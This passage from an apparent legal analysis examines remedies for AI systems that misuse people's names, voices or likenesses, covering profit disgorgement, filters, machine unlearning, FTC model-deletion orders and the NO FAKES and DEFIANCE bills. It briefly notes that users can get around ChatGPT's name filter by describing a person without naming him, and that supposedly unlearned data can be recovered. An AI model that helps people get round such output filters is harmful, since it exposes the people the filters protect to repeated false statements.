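Angwin could also dispute the even split between names and feedback by pointing to the company's own store for AI agents, which uses a 70/30 revenue split. Attributing 70% to the names would raise the top row to $3.92 million. Superhuman would answer that people who build an agent for the store do some work, while Angwin did none. It could also argue that the names added little, because anyone can ask a chatbot for the same thing. A TechRadar columnist, in *‘The feature was not a good feature’*, asked Google's Gemini to comment on an article as Stephen King would and got a detailed answer. Still, Superhuman chose to use the names when it could have sold the feedback without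 them.

Courts have dealt with this kind of uncertainty before. In 1940 the US Supreme Court upheld an award of a fifth of a film's net profit to the playwrights whose play the studio MGM had copied. The rest came from the stars, the director and MGM's own work. Experts had put the play's share at no more than 12%, but the lower court deliberately favoured the playwrights because MGM had mixed the sources of profit. A judge could treat the names in Expert Review the same way.

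If Angwin sued alone, she would also struggle to show that her name caused any profit. Without it, the software would have picked another journalist, and hardly any customers would have left. Superhuman could say the same about each of the 300 people and conclude that none of them caused any profit, although without any of them it would have had no experts to sell. A class can claim what the names earned together, so disgorgement for this kind of product depends heavily on class certification.

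### Face-swap clips as advertisements

Kyland Young, a runner-up on the television show *Big Brother*, brought a class action in California against NeoCortext, the maker of Reface, an app that lets users swap faces with celebrities in film and television clips. Young says that the free, watermarked clips advertise a paid subscription that removes the watermark. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeal court, let the case go ahead. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Young v. NeoCortext, Inc*, the judges accepted that copyright law did not displace his claim, because it concerned the use of his likeness to advertise Reface. They also inferred knowledge from his allegation that users could search the clips for particular people. Grammarly's customers could not choose a reviewer, so Angwin cannot rely on the same inference.

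The ruling did not deal with money, but the profit from an app of this kind may be easier to work out than Grammarly's, because the company can see what each user did just before paying. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 users made a clip with Young's face and 3% of them subscribed within a day, compared with 2.5% of users who made a clip showing no real person. His face would have brought in 50 extra subscribers, and at $30 each NeoCortext would have gained $1,500 before costs.

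A similar comparison might help the claimants in a Californian case against 6Sense, a sales software company. They say it shows people's profiles next to prompts to buy a paid plan, according to Midpage's *Ambrozewicz v. 6Sense Insights, Inc* (2025).

The 50 extra subscribers are a poor measure of what the whole celebrity collection earned. Some users who made a Young clip would have subscribed after swapping faces with another celebrity, and others may have installed Reface only because it had so many celebrities. To estimate those earnings, the court would need to know how many people would pay for a face-swap app with no celebrities in it.

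### Companies without a profit

Sacra's *Why Grammarly bought Superhuman* describes Grammarly as profitable, which is unusual among companies selling AI tools. Many others spend more on computing and research than they earn, and hope that growth will pay for it later. If a court subtracted all of that spending from its revenue, a loss-making company could clone voices for years and owe nothing under this remedy.

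The rules on deductions limit how far a wrongdoer can use its general costs to reduce the profit it must hand over. In 2000 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a company that had copied a design could subtract only costs directly attributable to the copies, not general overheads. American judges are also strict about the overheads of deliberate copyright infringers. Suppose a start-up loses $50 million a year, but a feature built on cloned voices brings in $400,000 and costs $100,000 to run. Under the German rule its profit from the voices is $300,000, regardless of its other losses.

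The rule doesn't help if the feature is free. The company then gains users, data and a stronger pitch to investors, none of which appears as income. Lovo played a clone of the voice actor Linnea Sage in a pitch to investors, yet told her lawyers that sales were negligible. American restitution law covers indirect gains that a court can identify and measure, if they are not too remote. Investors' money would be hard to recover, because they also invest for the team, the software and the size of the market. A better-trained voice model might be the most valuable thing the company keeps, and only an order to delete it would take it away.

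A claimant facing a loss-making company should usually ask for the licence fee, which is due whether or not the defendant made any money. LeBron James has asked for both the profit and the market value from PlayVision. Because PlayVision is a young betting app, the market value is almost certainly higher than the profit.

### False statements that earn nothing

Google's false AI summary about the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac may have appeared next to advertisements. If 20,000 people searched his name while the summary was up, at five cents a search, Google would have made only $1,000. None of that would be profit from the falsehood, because an accurate summary would have earned the same amount.

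American courts have been reluctant to order disgorgement for libel, even when the falsehood makes money. In 1949 a New York court refused to let a man claim a publisher's profits from a book that he said had defamed him. Swiss law is more open to such claims, but its leading cases concern newspapers that chose a story because it would sell. MacIsaac's case differs because nobody at Google chose to call him a sex offender.

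Even when a company sells the misattribution, its profit can bear little relation to the harm, as Grammarly's Expert Review shows. According to the Authors Guild's *Authors Are Suing Grammarly*, Angwin said that one tip under her name told the user to add an anecdote about a fictional person, advice that could end a journalist's career. That tip probably earned Grammarly no more than a harmless one about a headline. To recover for the damage to her reputation, Angwin needs compensatory damages.

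### Whether saved precautions count as profit

Google may also have gained by not spending money to prevent the MacIsaac summary. A company can check statements about crimes against court records, test a product on lists of private people, or ask permission before using a name. A company that skips these steps saves what they would have cost.

Courts already treat some savings as gains. In 1946 the Supreme Court of Washington State held that a company that had secretly used another man's egg-washing machine during the wartime labour shortage had to pay him based on the wages it had saved, although he had not been using the machine. The American Law Institute also counts saved expenditure as profit when someone deliberately breaks a contract. Superhuman saved the fees and staff time that getting permission from hundreds of writers would have required, and an award of that saving would be close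 to an ordinary licence award.

An older case went the other way. In the 1880s a New Orleans fire company saved more than $40,000 by keeping fewer men and horses than its contract required. The city sued to recover the saving in 1891 and lost, because it could not show that any fire had done more damage as a result. Many legal scholars think the decision was wrong. But the company had promised the men and horses only to the city, whereas a check on an AI system protects everyone the system might describe.

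Suppose a provider could check each answer about a living person for a tenth of a cent, gives 2 billion such answers a year and does not bother. It has saved $2 million. Suppose also that the missing check let through false statements about 10,000 people, one of whom appeared in 500 answers. A court could calculate that person's share in three ways, all of them awkward:

- The checks on the answers about that person would have cost 50 cents.
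- An equal share of the saving among those harmed is $200, and most of them will never come forward.
- The whole saving is $2 million, which would leave nothing for anybody who sued later.

The claimant would also have to prove which precaution the provider should have taken, what it would have cost and that it would have caught the error. Walters, the radio host who sued OpenAI, lost partly because he offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done. American restitution law also reserves disgorgement for conscious wrongdoers, and most failures to test are careless rather than deliberate. A court is therefore unlikely to award an individual claimant the cost of a general testing programme.

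The claim becomes much more plausible once a victim has complained. If a company receives a notice, confirms that the statement is false and decides that a correction isn't worth an engineer's time, it has knowingly saved money at that person's expense. Robby Starbuck might be able to argue this if the notices he sent Google in 2025 list the same falsehoods. The award would be small next to compensation for the harm, perhaps a few thousand dollars for the work the company avoided.

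Regulators can count savings more easily because they do not have to divide them among victims. The US Environmental Protection Agency has calculated since the 1980s what polluters saved by installing equipment late or not at all, and it includes that amount in the penalties it seeks. A data protection authority could do the same with a company that skipped accuracy checks, since the EU's rules on fines already list financial benefits and avoided losses as factors to consider. The money would go to the state, not to the people the false statements described.

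## Ordering a feature withdrawn or a model deleted

Awarding a voice actor all the money a company earned from cloning her voice does not stop anyone from using the clone. For that, she needs an order directed at the software, which may require the company to take down one clip or to destroy a model that cost millions to train.

In the United States, a claimant seeking a permanent injunction has to satisfy a four-part test, which Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, expects courts to apply to AI models too. The judge asks whether the claimant has suffered an injury that can't be undone, whether money would be enough, whether granting the order would burden the company far more than refusing it would burden the claimant, and whether the order would harm the public. The order should also go no further than the harm requires.

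### Orders from mild to severe

| Order | What the company has to do | How anyone can check |
|---|---|---|
| Stop one use | Take down a clip, an advertisement or a false statement | Look for it |
| Block a name or voice | Filter what users request and what the system produces | Try to get round the filter |
| Withdraw a feature | Switch off a function for every user | Open the product |
| Remove a person's data | Delete their recordings, pictures or text from the training files | Inspect the company's storage, or accept its signed statement |
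| Retrain | Build the model again without that data | Inspect the training records |
| Delete the model | Destroy the trained parameters and all copies | Mostly accept a signed statement, since a copy is easy to hide |

An AI system words its answers differently each time, so a company could obey an order against one sentence and still publish the same falsehood. German courts usually interpret such an order as also covering later statements with the same core meaning. Google therefore could not get around the Munich injunction over its AI Overviews just by rewording the false statements.

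OpenAI seems to have tried a blunt filter on names. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names, including those of Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, and Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had earlier falsely accused both men. Anyone can quickly test such a filter, but it also blocks answers about other people named Brian Hood, and users can get around it by asking about the mayor without naming him.

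A voice filter compares each recording the system makes with a sample of the actor's speech and rejects close matches. A threshold that is too loose lets imitations through, and one that is too strict stops customers who happen to sound like her from using their own voices. Wilf-Townsend warns that filters and extra training make a forbidden output rarer but don't rule it out, especially when users are determined to get it. A judge who orders a filter would have to decide how many failures violate the order.

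Withdrawal suits a feature with one purpose. When Grammarly's owner switched off Expert Review, every subscriber could see that it was gone. An order to withdraw a tool is harder to get when the tool has many lawful uses. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) barred the AI writing company Rytr from selling a service that generated customer reviews, because subscribers could use it to post fake ones. The FTC has since cancelled the order. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation*, this suggests that the agency will want evidence of harm to consumers before it calls such a product unfair.

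Deleting a person's recordings from the training files stops the company from using them again, but it does not change a model that has already learned from them. The FTC went no further than this in 2023, when it accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant. Amazon could not use the deleted recordings to build or improve models, but it kept the models it had. Deleting a file also does not guarantee that its contents are gone, since Google researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce more than 10,000 passages of its training data word for word. Nor does deletion prevent invented accusations, such as the false claim that Arve Hjalmar Holmen had murdered his sons, which presumably appeared in no training file.

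### What unlearning can and cannot show

The sure way to remove someone's data from a model is to retrain the model without it. Stanford's AI Index, which Wilf-Townsend cites, put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at about $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra at about $191 million. Those models are a few years old, but costs on that scale explain why companies look for cheaper methods.

Machine unlearning is the main candidate for removing material from a model without retraining it from scratch. Engineers train the finished model a little more, pushing it away from the material to be removed. They usually mix in other material so that its general ability does not collapse. Ideally, the result behaves as if the model had never been trained on the removed data. The obvious test is to compare it with a model retrained without that data, but a company that had such a model could use it instead.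 Researchers can make the comparison only on models small enough to retrain.

Unlearning methods have had discouraging results so far. MUSE, a 2024 benchmark cited by Wilf-Townsend, found that they generally failed to hide that a model had trained on the removed text, and that they could make the model worse at other tasks. Other researchers have recovered much of the supposedly forgotten material by compressing a model or training it briefly on related text. A test can therefore prove that a model still contains removed material, but finding none may only mean that the tester asked the wrong questions. Inspecting the parameters does not settle the question either, because different training sets can in principle produce the same parameters.

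A general voice-cloning model can copy a speaker it never trained on, using a few seconds of audio that a user uploads. If an actor won an order to retrain the model from scratch without her recordings, the new model would copy her as well as the old one did. In 2025 researchers trained such a model to produce a random voice when given one person's sample. That comes closer to what she wants, but it is effectively a filter inside the model, and the company needs recordings of her to build it.

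### Model deletion since 2019

The FTC first ordered a company to delete its models in November 2019. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had collected data on more than 50 million Facebook users through an app that promised not to collect identifying information. The order required deletion of the data and any algorithms that "originated, in whole or in part" from it. The company had already closed and did not contest the case.

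Earlier that year the FTC settled with Google for $170 million over children's data and with Facebook for $5 billion over privacy, and let both keep what they had built with the data. JOLT Digest, an online law and technology publication at Harvard, reports that Commissioner Rohit Chopra contrasted those settlements with the next deletion order, against the photo storage app Ever. Its maker, Everalbum, had trained face recognition software on customers' pictures after misleading them about their choices. The 2021 settlement gave Everalbum ninety days to delete the resulting models, according to the law firm Mintz (2024).

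The FTC put similar terms into settlements with WW (formerly Weight Watchers) in 2022, the school platform Edmodo and the camera maker Ring in 2023, and several data sellers in 2024 and January 2025. Ring had to delete the old recordings but could keep a model built from them if deleting the model was technically infeasible. In December 2023, the FTC announced a settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its stores' use of face recognition, which had led staff to stop innocent customers as shoplifters. The FTC did not accuse Rite Aid of collecting the images illegally, but the company still had to delete models derived from the images and tell others who had received them to do the same.

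The FTC may have favored deletion partly because it had lost another tool. In 2021 the US Supreme Court held that the agency could not use its main injunction power to make companies give up past profits. Wilf-Townsend thinks the ruling does not affect deletion orders, because they take no money and are forward-looking. In a Jotwell review of his article, the law professor Margot Kaminski suggests that commissioners may have been building a replacement. No company fought any of these orders in court, so no judge tested them.

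The agency has since become more cautious. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, Law360, 2026) reports that Commissioner Mark Meador said on March 30, 2026, that people see deletion as one of "the more extreme measures". He kept the option open but added that a remedy has to solve the problem. The same day, the FTC reached a settlement in which the dating site OkCupid paid nothing. OkCupid had given about three million users' photographs to the face recognition company Clarifai in 2014.

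The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, but in April the company certified that it had deleted the photographs and told Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office that it had also deleted the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. Trahan welcomed the deletions but said the FTC should never have settled for less, PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026) reported. The models were presumably not worth much by then, since they were built on photographs from 2014.

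In January 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model built on data about some 40 million people. The EU's data protection authorities have said that they may order the erasure of a model. Texas sought deletion when it sued Meta over face recognition, but settled without it. The New York Times wants a court to order the destruction of OpenAI's models that contain the newspaper's articles.

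All of these cases concern profiling, recognition or copied text. Those nearest to a digital replica involved software that identified people by their faces but did not imitate them. A performer seeking deletion of a model could borrow from the newspaper's argument. US copyright law lets a court order the destruction of "articles by means of which" someone can make unlawful copies, and Tennessee's publicity statute, which covers voices, has a similar clause. Its drafters had film negatives and master tapes in mind, so a court would have to decide whether the clause covers a trained model.

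### Deterrence against proportion

Supporters of deletion believe a company should not profit from data it took illegally. Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that the message to companies thinking of collecting data illegally should be "Not worth it". A company that is only fined keeps the model, continues to earn money from it and uses it to help train the next one. If the fine is smaller than those earnings, the company has profited from breaking the law. Deletion takes the model away without the regulator having to work out its value.

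Wilf-Townsend accepts most of this for a company like Cambridge Analytica, whose models depended on the illegal data. He objects to the FTC's phrase "in whole or in part", which he calls a "no bad bytes" rule. He estimates that the complete works of Shakespeare made up about 0.000009% of GPT-4's training data. If using them had been illegal, the FTC's wording would have required OpenAI to destroy the whole model, even though hardly anyone uses it for sonnets. A single 500-word blog post would have the same effect. Ordinary disgorgement takes only the profit that the wrong caused, so he thinks the name "algorithmic disgorgement" makes the remedy sound better supported in law than it is.

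He also worries about private claimants. A regulator may choose its cases sensibly, but a litigant with a small claim could threaten a company's main asset and collect a settlement unrelated to any harm. He wants judges to ask:

- How much of the model's value comes from the unlawful data? If most of it does, deletion is usually fair.
- Did the company know it was breaking the law, or did it carelessly or innocently buy a bad dataset?
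- Who would suffer more, the claimant if the model survives or the company and its customers if it doesn't?
- Would a filter, further training or a fee do the job?

On the third question, he compares the model to a building that extends slightly onto a neighbour's land. If the builder did not know about the overlap and demolition would cost far more than the strip is worth, courts often let the building stand and make the builder pay the neighbour. The comparison holds only while the harm to the neighbour is small. If a model keeps revealing a person's private information and no filter can stop it, the balance may favour deletion even when she contributed almost nothing to the model's value.

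Kaminski objects that the first question brings back the valuation problem that deletion was supposed to avoid. She has a point about models in the middle, such as a general model with valuable further training on stolen data, but at the extremes a rough estimate is enough.

Lee (2025), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, distinguishes two reasons for deleting a model. Deleting a model because it was built on illegally collected data works like disgorgement, while deleting one because its outputs do harm is closer to a product recall. She thinks deletion fits the first case if the data mattered to the model, but rarely fits the second, because most harmful outputs come from how somebody used a tool that also has harmless uses. Her exception is a tool that does damage whenever anyone uses it as intended, such as the recruitment software that Amazon scrapped after it marked down women's applications.

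Lee also considers who bears the cost of deletion. Rite Aid bought its face recognition from suppliers and did not build models, so the deletion order probably cost it almost nothing. The penalty could also miss the wrongdoer in a voice case. If a recording agent lies to an actor and sells her recordings to a developer who believes the paperwork, deletion punishes the developer while the agent keeps the fee. When many products run on one general model, deleting it also breaks the products of firms that did nothing wrong. Lee prefers narrower orders, including unlearning and further training, though she concedes that the techniques are immature.

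Supporters of model deletion can answer that regulators catch few violations, so the penalty has to exceed the harm in any one case. Wilf-Townsend agrees that this can justify a penalty that is a multiple of the harm, but a rule that requires deleting the same model whether the violation involved one blog post or a million stolen recordings does not scale the penalty to the harm.

### A single-actor model and a general one

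Suppose a company tricks an actor into recording ten hours of speech and sells a voice clone built only from those recordings. All of the clone's value comes from her, the company knew what it was doing, and customers can switch to another voice. The answers to all of Wilf-Townsend's questions favour deletion. Lee's test does too, because the company did wrong in obtaining the recordings. A judge could order deletion without much worry, and the company's lawyers would expect that.

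A voice clone is usually a small add-on to a general speech model, so the judge should order the company to delete only the add-on. The order must also cover the recordings, because the company could use them to rebuild the clone. It must cover any speech the clone has produced too, or the company could generate a few thousand sentences in the person's voice, delete the clone and train a new one on those sentences.

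A deletion order ends a company's future income from a clone but doesn't recover its past profits. Suppose an actor's clone cost €5,000 to make and has brought in €4,000 a month for a year. Deletion alone leaves the company €43,000 ahead, before running costs, so the actor still needs a claim for past profits. If the company expected two more years of sales, the order costs it €96,000 in future income. It might offer her part of that to keep the clone, and because she can refuse, she would have much more bargaining power than someone owed a licence fee. The FTC could hardly sell permission in the same way.

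Suppose a developer spent $50 million training a general voice model on two million hours of speech, including 20 hours of hers. Users sometimes get it to imitate her. Her recordings are 0.001% of the data, which would make her share of the cost $500. Thousands of businesses, from audiobook publishers to hospitals, may depend on the model. A voice filter would prevent most imitations, while deletion might prevent none in the long run, because the developer's next model could copy her from an uploaded sample. No sensible judge would order deletion, and a developer that knows this has no reason to change its behaviour.

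Even a remote threat of deletion has some value to a claimant in a negotiation. If the developer thought there was one chance in a thousand of losing a $50 million model, it might rationally pay $50,000 to settle with her, a hundred times her share of the cost. Wilf-Townsend fears this kind of extortion. But once a few courts have refused to order deletion, the threat is worth almost nothing to her.

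If the developer had taken most of the two million hours without permission, the performers could show in a class action that most of the model's value came from them. Deletion would then become a serious possibility, though the harm to businesses that rely on the model would still be a reason against it.

On her own, the actor would do better to ask for the filter and a payment each time it fails. Wilf-Townsend suggests a fee for every forbidden output, which a court could set above the market rate as a deterrent. A fee of $500 per imitation would give the developer a reason to improve the filter, and the judge would not have to choose the technology. But someone would have to count the imitations, and the logs are on the developer's computers. An open-weight model has no central logs, and neither a filter order nor a deletion order would reach copies already downloaded.

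## Fixed sums per violation and punitive damages

A court that made a developer pay $500 for each imitation its filter let through would be setting the amount after the wrong had occurred. Legislators can set an amount in advance through statutory damages. Judges and juries decide punitive damages case by case.

### Why legislators name a figure

Most people whose voice or face an AI tool copies can prove little financial loss. Suppose an advertiser uses a cloned voice in one online clip and the actor can show that she lost a $400 job. If her lawyer spends 30 hours on the case at $400 an hour and she pays the bill herself, as is usual in the United States, she spends $12,000 to recover $400. If the law instead sets damages at $5,000 and makes the advertiser pay her lawyer, she keeps the $5,000. She also doesn't need an agent to testify about her usual rates, and both sides know roughly what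 the case is worth, which makes it easier to settle.

American copyright law has long used this method. An owner who registered a work in time can ask for $750 to $30,000 per work instead of proving a loss, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful.

### The NO FAKES bill's scale

The NO FAKES bill, as reported by the US Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2026, would give the claimant either a fixed sum or her actual damages plus the profits attributable to the use, whichever is greater.

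| Defendant | For publishing a replica | For offering a tool built to copy specific people |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | $5,000 per work | $5,000 per product |
| Company that is not an online service | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per product |
| Online service that made a good-faith effort to follow the notice rules | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per product |
| Online service that made no such effort | $5,000 per display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work | $750,000 per product |

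Here, "online services" mainly means sites for user uploads. Other services, such as app stores, count only if they have registered an agent to receive complaints.

A claimant who wins also recovers reasonable legal fees, but a defendant who wins recovers them only if the claimant sued in bad faith. Suing is therefore much less risky than under California's publicity statute, which requires the loser to pay the winner's legal fees.

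The court may add uncapped punitive damages if the defendant acted wilfully and with malice or fraud, knew that the conduct was illegal, or deliberately avoided finding out whether it was. Few companies could plausibly deny knowing that their conduct was illegal after receiving a lawyer's letter that quoted the statute.

The NO FAKES Act is not yet law. The bill is the fourth version in roughly three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The committee approved it unanimously on June 18, with Ted Cruz voting in favor. On September 30 Senator Marsha Blackburn tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Cruz objected, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

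No floor vote appears to have followed by early December, and the bill lapses if it does not pass both houses before this Congress ends in January 2027. It would cover only conduct after its enactment, so neither LeBron James nor the actors suing Lovo could use it for past conduct.

### One clip and one tool

Suppose a fan makes a fake recording of a singer, posts it, and leaves it up after she objects. The site that hosts it receives a valid notice, ignores it, and shows the clip another 40 times. A programmer sells an app whose only function is to imitate her.

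| Defendant | Calculation | Fixed sum |
|---|---|---|
| The fan | 1 work × $5,000 | $5,000 |
| The site, if it normally follows the notice rules | 1 work × $25,000 | $25,000 |
| The site, if it made no good-faith effort to follow them | 40 displays × $5,000 | $200,000 |
| The same site after 150 displays or more | Capped | $750,000 |
| The programmer, selling alone | 1 product × $5,000 | $5,000 |
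| The programmer's company, selling from its own website | 1 product × $25,000 | $25,000 |
| A neglectful upload site that offers the app after a notice | 1 product × $750,000 | $750,000 |

The fan owes $5,000 whether six people or ten million hear the recording. The site's total depends mostly on whether a judge thinks it made a good-faith effort. One missed notice might not disprove that effort, but the bill presumes an upload site made none if it never registered an agent. Each of the 40 showings might also count twice, since streaming a clip to somebody is arguably both a display and a transmission, which would bring the total to $400,000.

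The bill does not define "work". If the fan cut the recording into ten short clips, the singer could claim $50,000 for ten works, and the fan would argue that the clips were all parts of one work.

Oddly, the company that built the app would owe $25,000, while a careless site that merely carried it would owe 30 times as much. This is because the bill does not treat a website as an online service if its main function is to offer such a tool. The drafters presumably wanted to deny those companies the protections that hosts get, and the lower sum seems to be a side effect. The company could still owe far more than $25,000. The singer can ask for the company's profits instead, and the company loses the safe harbour that protects general toolmakers from claims over what customers publish. If a court held it responsible for 100 customers' recordings, it could owe another $2.5 million.

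### What other laws would pay her

| Law | Fixed sum | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's publicity statute | At least $750, plus profits | In force |
| California's rule on replicas of dead performers | At least $10,000 | In force since 2025 |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | None | In force since July 2024 |
| Federal law on disclosing real intimate images | $150,000 | In force since 2022 |
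| DEFIANCE Act, on sexual deepfakes | $150,000, or $250,000 in some cases | Passed by the Senate only |

California's $750 minimum dates from 1984 and would be more than $2,000 if it had kept up with inflation. California courts have refused to multiply it by the number of times a name is used. In *Miller v. Collectors Universe* (2008), a company put a former employee's name on 14,060 certificates of authenticity for collectibles. He asked for $750 per certificate, more than $10.5 million, and the appeal court allowed him $750 in total. If the Grammarly class had 300 members, as in the earlier calculation, the minimum would add only $225,000 to any claim for profits, which would barely cover the lawyers' fees.

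Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act, the claimant still has to prove her loss or the defendant's profit, and the award triples only if the victim is a member of the armed forces. A Nashville nurse whose voice was used in a local advertisement might therefore win and get almost nothing, whereas the NO FAKES bill would give her $25,000 for the same advertisement.

An Illinois law on biometric data, including voiceprints, shows how fixed sums can add up when each use counts as a separate violation. The law sets $1,000 for a careless violation and $5,000 for a reckless or deliberate one. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court held that the restaurant chain White Castle had committed a new violation every time an employee scanned a finger to log in. The company estimated that it could owe $17 billion to about 9,500 people. The legislature changed the law the next year so that each person can recover only once.

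### The DEFIANCE Act

The U.S. Senate's *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* would extend the 2022 law on real intimate images to sexual forgeries that a reasonable person could not tell from authentic images. A victim could sue people who knowingly made, shared or requested such an image, if they knew or recklessly ignored that she had not consented. She would receive $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. She could instead claim her actual damages, including the defendant's profits. The court could also award punitive damages and legal costs, and order the defendant to delete the image. She would have ten years to sue.

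The Senate passed the bill unanimously on January 13, 2026, during the uproar over sexualised images on X, as Bloomberg Government's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026) reported. The House of Representatives has not voted on it, and this bill too lapses when the Congress ends. Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, went to the Capitol on November 17 to ask for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026).

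Its $150,000 is 30 times what an individual would owe for publishing a replica under the NO FAKES bill. The higher sum makes sense because victims of sexual images have no lost licence fee or booking to claim. But the user who typed the prompt would be mainly liable for it. The women suing xAI would have to show that the company "knowingly produced" each image, and xAI would say that its software responds to millions of users and that no employee saw the result. An image that put a clothed woman in a bikini would probably not qualify for the $150,000 anyway, since the bill that sets it covers only nudity and sexual acts.

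### Sums that ignore the harm

A fixed sum can be far too high for a trivial case. A teenager who clones a classmate's voice for a joke that six friends hear would owe the classmate the same $5,000 as a fan whose clone reached ten million listeners, plus the cost of a lawyer. The exclusion for prompt removal would probably not help the teenager, who knew from the start that the classmate had not agreed. The Senate could have used a range, as copyright law does, so that a court could choose a lower sum for a minor case.

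The US Constitution limits fixed sums only loosely. In 1919 the Supreme Court upheld awards of $75 each, under an Arkansas law, to two sisters whom a railway had overcharged by 66 cents apiece. The awards were more than 100 times the loss, but the Court held that a penalty is unlawful only if it is wildly out of proportion to the offence.

Large totals are more vulnerable to constitutional challenge. A jury found that the marketing company ViSalus had made about 1.85 million illegal automated calls, so at $500 each it owed $925 million. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, told the trial judge to consider whether that total was unconstitutionally severe, even though $500 for one call was not. The NO FAKES bill would not prevent a similar dispute, because its cap applies to each work, and a site that ignored notices about 2,000 popular clips could owe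 $1.5 billion.

Federal courts also require a real injury. The credit bureau TransUnion had marked people's files as possible matches with a government list that included terrorists and drug traffickers, only because their names were similar. A jury awarded 8,185 people about $984 each in statutory damages and $6,353 each in punitive damages. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 people whose files had gone to outside businesses during the period covered by the lawsuit could recover for those alerts. A person falsely accused by a chatbot would face the same obstacle in federal court if nobody else had read the accusation, whatever minimum damages Congress set.

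Defamation law also limits fixed sums, because courts cannot presume damages on matters of public concern without proof of actual malice. A statute that set $5,000 for every careless AI falsehood about a crime would in effect presume damages, and a court would probably strike it down where the matter was of public concern. So fixed sums are readily available for cloned voices and fake nudes, but probably not for many of the invented convictions that cause people to lose work.

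### Limits on punitive awards

In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court overturned $145 million in punitive damages awarded on top of $1 million in compensation. It said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Tom Waits's punitive award against Frito-Lay was a little over five times his compensation, so it would probably survive today. But a voice actor who proved a loss of $1,200 could expect at most about nine times that, or $10,800, in punitive damages, which would do little to deter a large company.

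The court left room for higher ratios where especially bad conduct caused little financial loss. Another federal appeal court used that exception in 2003 for two guests bitten by bedbugs at a motel whose managers knew about the infestation and kept renting out rooms. Each guest received $5,000 in compensation and $186,000 in punitive damages, a ratio of about 37 to one. A court could apply the same reasoning to a company that knowingly kept selling a clone after a complaint. It is unclear whether a judge would compare the punitive award with the actor's $1,200 loss or with a statutory sum of $5,000 or $25,000.

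### Satire and the cost of guessing wrong

The most serious objection to the NO FAKES sums concerns lawful material. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, opposes the bill, and Trendacosta (2026) calls it "another layer of internet censorship" in *Tell Congress*. Cruz asked on the Senate floor whether the AI images that President Trump shares, or satire from sites such as The Onion, could break the law. Two other Republicans on the committee, Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt, had raised similar concerns in June, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* (2026).

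A site has to decide whether a clip falls within the bill's exemptions before any court has ruled. Suppose a site receives a notice about a comedy clip that will earn it $5 in advertising, and its lawyers think there is a 90% chance that the clip is lawful. If the site removes the clip, it normally owes the comedian nothing, even if the clip was lawful. If it keeps the clip up and loses in court, it owes at least $25,000 plus the claimant's legal fees. The expected cost of keeping it up is therefore more than $2,500, and the site would need to be over 99.98% sure that the clip is lawful for the $5 to justify the risk.

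Supporters of the NO FAKES Act reply that it protects free speech with a counter-notice process for clips that sites remove wrongly, as MusicRow's *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act Toward Passage* (2026) reported. A comedian whose clip was removed would have to sign the counter-notice before a notary, explain under penalty of perjury why the clip is lawful, and accept that the claimant can sue in federal court. The site could then restore the clip after at least 14 days, but it would not have to, so a sketch about a candidate removed the week before an election would stay down until after the vote.

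The penalty for false notices is a better safeguard. A person who knowingly misdescribes a clip, or never considers in good faith whether an exemption applies, would owe $25,000 or the victim's losses and legal costs, whichever is larger. That would give publicists and record companies a reason to watch a clip before sending a notice. American copyright law has a similar rule without the fixed sum, and very few people have won money under it.

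The bill limits a site's liability to actual damages if the site had registered an agent and reasonably believed that the clip was not a digital replica. Read literally, this limit does not cover a site that knows the voice is cloned but reasonably believes the clip is satire. Extending the limit to that belief would considerably reduce the pressure on sites to remove borderline satire, because they could leave it up without risking a fixed sum.

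The DEFIANCE Act has drawn less opposition on this point, since it would not require sites to remove anything. Fight for the Future's digital rights campaign page *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* supports the bill because its narrow wording keeps lawful speech safe.

### Small change for a large firm

Grammarly's owner claims to earn $700 million a year. At that rate, it takes in $25,000 about every 19 minutes and $750,000 in less than ten hours. If a national advertiser gained a million dollars from a cloned voice, the fixed sum of $25,000 would be 2.5% of the gain. The claimant could ask for the profit instead, but she would then have to show how much of it her voice produced, which the fixed sum was meant to spare her.

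S&P Global (2026) reports that major technology firms support the bill, as do Hollywood and the record industry. The technology firms may think that one national rule and a safe harbour for general tools outweigh the risk of having to pay the fixed sums. A company that follows the notice rules can expect to pay very little, so the $750,000 maximum mainly gives upload sites a reason to run a working complaints system.

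### Why most European courts refuse to punish

Most European legal systems separate compensation from punishment. To punish someone, the state has to bring a case under criminal or similar rules, which require a higher standard of proof and protect against a second penalty for the same act. Civil defendants have fewer protections. European lawyers also ask why a penalty for a public wrong should go to one victim, who would receive more than she lost.

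In 1992 Germany's Federal Court of Justice enforced the compensation in a $750,260 Californian judgment for the sexual abuse of a boy. It refused to enforce the $400,000 in punitive damages because, it said, punishment belongs to the state. An American performer who won punitive damages against a German AI voice company probably could not collect them from its assets in Germany. The company could also argue that a fixed sum far above any likely loss, such as $750,000 for one clip, was partly a penalty.

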